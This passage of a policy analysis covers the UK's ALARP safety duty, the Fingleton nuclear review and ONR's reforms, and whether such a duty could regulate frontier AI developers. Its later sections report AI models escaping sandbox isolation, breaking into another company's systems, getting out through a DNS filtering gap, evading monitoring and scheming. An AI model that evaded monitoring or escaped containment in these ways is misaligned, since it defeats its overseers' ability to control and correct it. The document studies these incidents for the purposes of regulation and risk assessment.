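- **Recommendation 6:** The government, not ONR, should define which nuclear risks are tolerable. It should direct ONR to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there are strong reasons not to.
- **Recommendation 7:** Regulators should review their numerical targets and guidance, and operators should decide which good practice is relevant to them.
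- **Recommendation 8:** New regulations should replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate.

Recommendation 6 would make a real difference to cheap precautions, because an operator whose risks were already broadly acceptable could usually decline them.

For Recommendation 8, Fingleton cited Lord Mance's criticism of gross disproportion in Baker and noted that other countries do not use the test. The nuclear industry has applied disproportion factors much like HSE's, from 1 at a Basic Safety Objective to 10 at a Basic Safety Level. Fingleton's new test would consider the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm, the cost, and whether the measure might prevent a "desirable activity". The Compensation Act 2006 already uses that phrase and allows courts to consider the same point in negligence claims. Using it here would be more controversial, because a company could cite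 the benefits of nuclear power as a reason to omit a precaution.

### The defence of the existing system

ONR has maintained that the objectives are a guide to where inspectors should stop, not targets for companies. Fingleton replied that both sides treat them as targets, which is unsurprising given that they are called objectives. His point is a stronger argument for clearer guidance than for weakening the legal duty.

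ONR also says that good practice is a regulatory concept and is not prescribed by law. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that a new ONR policy explains how inspectors should use good practice without lowering standards.

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex reject the case for reform more broadly. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the government has relied on assumption instead of evidence, played down the safety risks and never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. They suggest that the need to sustain Britain's submarine industry is a less visible motive. The missing comparison matters because Fingleton counts lower carbon emissions among the benefits of building nuclear plants faster. If wind farms could provide the same electricity sooner,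 that benefit would shrink. Fingleton's criticism of particular decisions, such as the 230-metre ramp, would still stand, because it does not depend on nuclear power being the best choice.

Fingleton described the dose targets as a substantial cost but gave no figure for how much they add to the price of a power station, so it is hard to tell whether relaxing them would lower that price much.

### What the government and ONR have done since

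In March 2026, the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) supported all 47 of the Fingleton review's recommendations, which the government had accepted in principle the previous November. It promised to implement them by the end of 2027 if Parliament's timetable allowed, but it was more cautious than the review about ALARP.

The government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, whereas Fingleton had wanted to replace the term. A definition could leave the test almost unchanged or weaken it considerably, depending on the wording. An annex to the response refers to clarifying the definition of "proportionality", having regard to Fingleton's suggestions, so either outcome remains possible. The government planned to consult on the change in summer 2026 and finish it by the end of the year, and said the change must not reduce protection for workers or the public.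 The response also states the existing test backwards, as whether the benefit is grossly disproportionate to the cost.

The government promised an independent expert panel on tolerability that would report by June 2026. The panel would consider whether ONR should treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP, but it would not change HSE's framework, the legal dose limits or the standard model of radiation harm.

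The government also plans to give ONR a statutory objective to further ministers' goals for growth, climate and national security. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) considers how the reforms might weaken regulatory independence. The concern has a British precedent, since Cullen wanted to take offshore safety away from a department that promoted oil production.

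ONR has moved faster on guidance. In June 2026 it revised its advice on safety cases, which had become long and complicated. *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (ONR, 2026) describes the aim as making them "a practical tool used by dutyholders to manage risk", much as Haddon-Cave had asked in 2009.

In July ONR (2026) began consulting on its revised safety assessment principles. It proposed renaming Basic Safety Objectives "Regulatory Focus Levels" to make clear that they guide inspectors and are not targets for companies. The figure for public exposure would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year. If an operator credibly estimated that exposure was below that level, inspectors would not seek further improvements, but the operator's legal duty would remain.

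ONR's new figure of 0.1 mSv does not follow from the old calculation. At a risk of 5% per sievert, 0.1 mSv implies an annual risk of 5 in a million. Yet ONR still places the boundary of the broadly acceptable region at 1 in a million and says that the new levels mark that boundary. It based the 0.1 mSv figure on likely doses around nuclear sites and how accurately people can measure them. Those may be good reasons for inspectors to focus elsewhere, but they do not explain why the acceptable risk should be five times higher.

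When the consultation opened in late July, ONR was still waiting for the expert panel's findings. Wangmo reported on 30 September that the definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. ONR still planned to publish its final principles by the end of 2026, and said it might revise them again to include work that would take longer.

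## Whether the duty would work for frontier AI

An AI developer working in Britain may already owe an ALARP duty. Section 3 of the 1974 Act, which protects people outside the workforce, applies to every industry. On its wording, a London company training a model that could help somebody make a pathogen would have to take reasonably practicable steps to stop the model from giving that help. A court might hesitate to apply the duty, because the harm would depend on another person's crime.

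The Act also has gaps that matter more for AI than for mines. It does not cover a bank's losses from a cyberattack, and it would be hard to apply to a company that trains its models in California. Section 6 places a similar duty on people who design or supply articles for use at work, but it is unclear whether a model running on a remote server counts as an "article".

The EU and several US states have written rules specifically for frontier AI. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework, its policy for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish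 such a framework. A company that violates its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

OpenAI (2026) has published a document matching its practices to both laws. The document covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally.

These rules mostly hold companies to standards they wrote themselves. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says three states have framework laws and objects that these laws do not guarantee an adequate framework.

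### The case for an ALARP duty

An ALARP duty would require a company not only to keep its own promises but also to look for hazards that no rule-maker had listed. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks, and none scored above 10% on looking for new kinds of risk.

The company would also carry the burden of proof, as employers do under the 1974 Act. Under most of the frameworks, the company "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". That wording would not be a defence if pausing had been reasonably practicable.

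The duty would also require more of companies as safeguards improved or became cheaper, whereas companies can loosen their own frameworks. For example, xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version. By then, its Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

The duty works only if the company can define the sacrifice needed to reduce a risk, estimate the risk well enough to weigh it against that sacrifice, and compare its controls with good practice. It also requires a competent outsider to challenge the company's reasoning, and a limit to how bad the worst case could be.

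### Estimating the risk

ALARP can work well for a narrow AI system. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), some of whose authors worked at HSE, studies a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. In a test on 246 images, the model passed 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound. The researchers assumed that a manual inspection cost £350, repairing a crack cost £1,000 and a minor failure cost about £50,000. This let them compare using the model alone, an inspector alone, or the model with an inspector checking its most serious findings. If cracks were the only defect, the combined approach would be preferable when more than 87% of the welds were sound.

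Nobody can fill in a similar table for a frontier model, because people can use it for almost anything and the worst outcomes have never happened. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five companies' frameworks and found that none specified how much risk the company would accept after taking precautions, and none provided for estimating probabilities. They also warn that tests show only the minimum a model can do. Users may later find ways to make it do more, and the model may hide some of its abilities.

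Stelling and colleagues found the same gap in all twelve frameworks. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

Defenders of ALARP can reply that British judges weighed risks for decades without numbers. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety engineers also accept qualitative arguments. Collman and colleagues still want companies to publish numbers, even if they are guesses, so that others can criticise them.

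The defenders are right about cheap precautions. A company can see that it should restrict who can copy its model without knowing the exact chance that somebody will steal it. But the decision whether to delay a model for six months may depend on how likely the model is to cause a disaster, and informed people's estimates of that differ by much more than a factor of ten.

Test results provide only part of what a company needs to estimate the risk of harm. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research used training to cut a model's rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. To estimate risk from those rates, the company would also need to know how often the model has a chance to scheme in real use, and whether it behaves the same way outside tests.

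### Finding good practice to compare against

AI companies have some good practice for a regulator to start from, but it is very uneven. Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria adapted partly from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best commitments |
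|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Controls on risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The scores measure written commitments, so a careful company that publishes little would do badly. The researchers work for SaferAI, which also helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third.

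A regulator could immediately ask for a lot on governance, such as an internal audit of safety decisions, but even the best commitments on risk analysis are weak. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus and warn that some emerging AI practices may undermine established risk management.

According to Feakins and colleagues, an AI safety case is usually an argument that a finished model is safe to release because tests have not found a serious problem. In aerospace, they write, nobody would call an aircraft safe merely because it had not crashed in tests, and engineers also have to justify their decisions throughout design.

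Copying HSE's approach could also set the standard too low. HSE enforces good practice rather than best practice, so a regulator following the same rule could not simply demand the 51% package. If it treated what most companies do as good practice, it would enforce a standard close to the median.

The regulator could instead decide what good practice should be. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. An AI regulator could reason the same way, though it would then have to avoid the ratchet that Fingleton described in the nuclear industry.

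### Challenging the developer's reasoning

Outsiders can find serious problems if a company gives them access. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

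This is good evidence that competent reviewers exist, but they had no power to stop the company from operating, and independent advice alone did not prevent the loss of the Nimrod. Internal checks are also weak. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a position similar to that of a chief risk officer.

ARI thinks there is no healthy market of private verifiers yet, so it wants government examiners to do the verification at first. Some examiners would supervise developers continuously, as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. ARI expects the number of examinations to strain the government more than a lack of expertise will. That may be optimistic, because *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that companies and regulators still have to build the capacity to review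 safety cases.

Placing the burden of proof on the developer would help a regulator with limited staff, because the regulator would not have to prove that a model was dangerous. It would still have to recognise a bad argument that the model was safe.

### Deciding what counts as a sacrifice

An AI company could count engineers' time, idle computers and revenue lost through delay as costs of a safety measure, by analogy with a power station that shuts down to fit a safety device. The more profitable a model is, the easier it would then be to argue against delaying it. The gross disproportion test only partly solves this problem.

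Losing ground to rivals is harder to classify. If every company has to take the same precaution, none falls behind the others, so a regulator could reasonably ignore the loss. But a British duty would not bind a competitor in China or California. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement might be difficult. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by AI companies, together with government measures that change their incentives.

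A company might also argue that if it slows down, a less careful rival will take the lead and make everyone less safe. The company should have to support this with evidence, like any other claim about risk. It would need to show that its delay would help the rival and that the rival is less careful. Several existing frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards.

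Delay can also deprive the public of useful products, such as tools for medical research. Fingleton's proposed test would let companies cite this kind of loss for nuclear power. If an AI law did the same, companies would have a powerful argument against almost any long pause, so Parliament would need to specify in the statute whether they could use it.

### When the harm has no clear limit

A mine roof collapse can kill only the miners near it, but some AI developers discuss whether AI could cause human extinction. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing extinction, the severity in a risk assessment would appear to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem because a company may deploy the model once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety.

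If the harm is infinite, any measure that makes it even slightly less likely has an infinite benefit. No finite cost can be disproportionate to that benefit, so the company would have to adopt every such measure and could never show that it had done enough. It might not be allowed to build the model at all.

One answer is to put a finite price on extinction. HSE's old checklist used £1.25 million per death, so 8 billion deaths would come to £10 quadrillion. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth £10 billion, or £100 billion with a disproportion factor of 10. For a reduction of one in a billion, the figures would be £10 million and £100 million. The spending limit therefore depends on a probability that nobody can estimate even roughly. The calculation also leaves out future generations.

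Courts could instead ignore very remote possibilities, since ONR's guidance refers to harm that is "reasonably foreseeable". This would spare companies from absurd demands. But the outcome would then depend mostly on which possibilities were judged too remote, rather than on weighing risks against the burden of reducing them.

HSE's upper limit on risk, which normally applies whatever the benefits, hardly matters for most factories, but for frontier AI it would have to do much of the work. HSE's criterion for accidents that kill many people offers a rough starting point. Fifty deaths at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year comes to 0.01 expected deaths a year. Keeping that product the same gives these limits for larger disasters:

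| Deaths | Maximum annual probability |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion |

Only the first row is HSE's criterion. The others are extrapolated from it, and HSE warns that the criterion may not suit different kinds of disaster. The extrapolation also assumes that a million deaths in one disaster are no worse than a million separate deaths, which many people would reject. Buhl and colleagues use a limit a hundred times stricter than the table's in an illustrative safety case, where even a 1 in 10 million annual chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is unacceptable.

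No AI company could demonstrate such low probabilities from experience. To be 95% confident that a disaster happens less than once in 100 million years, a company would need about 300 million years without one. Nuclear engineers can estimate the probability of very rare accidents by combining the failure rates of separate barriers, because they know a lot about how pumps and valves fail. But AI models can look for ways around their barriers. During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

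If the company has to prove that it meets a limit, and nobody knows how to prove this, the limit becomes a ban. Collman and colleagues might welcome a ban, since they think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding. Critics can fairly object that this approach could ban any new technology for which somebody can imagine a terrible outcome. A regulator could partly answer this objection by applying the limit only to models that show some sign of the capabilities needed to cause the disaster.

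### Applying the test to OpenAI's pause

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) traces this to a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

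During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it fixed. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes further measures, including a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

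An ALARP assessment would weigh the harm an escaped model might do, multiplied by how much the pause and the new controls made that harm less likely, against eleven days of lost training, staff time, delayed revenue and any lasting disadvantage from training models offline.

Suppose, for illustration, that the measures cost £100 million and a serious escape would do £10 billion of damage. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to adopt them if they reduced the chance of such an escape by at least 1 in 1,000. With a factor of 1, the reduction would need to be at least 1 in 100. The July and September incidents show that escapes can happen, but not how often one would do £10 billion of damage.

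The assessment would also have to cover measures OpenAI did not take, such as waiting for METR and Redwood to verify its fixes. If this would have taken a few more weeks, OpenAI would need to show that the delay was grossly disproportionate to the extra assurance, and its own confidence in the fixes would not be enough to show that.

A regulator might also ask why the models were not already training offline. Adopting this precaution after the incident does not prove that OpenAI should have adopted it before. In Marshall v Gotham, the House of Lords did not count a similar change against the mine owner. But the danger in that case was very rare, whereas OpenAI had seen its models break into another company's systems only two months earlier.

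While the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. The proposal goes further than most AI safety cases because it covers training as well as release. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Under an ALARP duty, companies would also have to explain in these documents which precautions they had rejected and why.

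### Alternatives to an ALARP duty

Governments could use other standards instead of ALARP or alongside it. Britain, for example, combines legal limits on radiation doses with the ALARP duty.

Many AI companies already use **capability thresholds**, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A threshold lets a company act before anyone is hurt and without estimating how likely a disaster is. But it does not show how strong the safeguards must be, which an ALARP duty could help determine. Many thresholds are also vague, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for setting them in numbers.

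Fixed risk limits, like the one Buhl and colleagues use, make explicit how much danger society will tolerate. They also prevent a company from justifying an enormous risk by a model's high profits. But nobody can yet measure whether a company has met them.

Prescriptive rules are easier to check than ALARP. ARI proposes minimum federal standards for companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would update the standards regularly and could relax technical requirements only if this preserved the public's margin of safety. Because rules can fall behind the technology, ARI would also let officials halt dangerous work in an emergency. Their orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. ALARP would not depend on officials spotting each new danger first,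 but companies would find it harder to know in advance what the law required.

**Liability** makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so it has a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts could already use voluntary AI standards to judge whether a developer took reasonable care. Liability could work well for moderate harm, but a company cannot pay for damage far beyond its assets. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power and capped operators' liability in 1957. For the worst outcomes there might be nobody left to sue, so a duty that applies before any accident has a clear advantage over liability.
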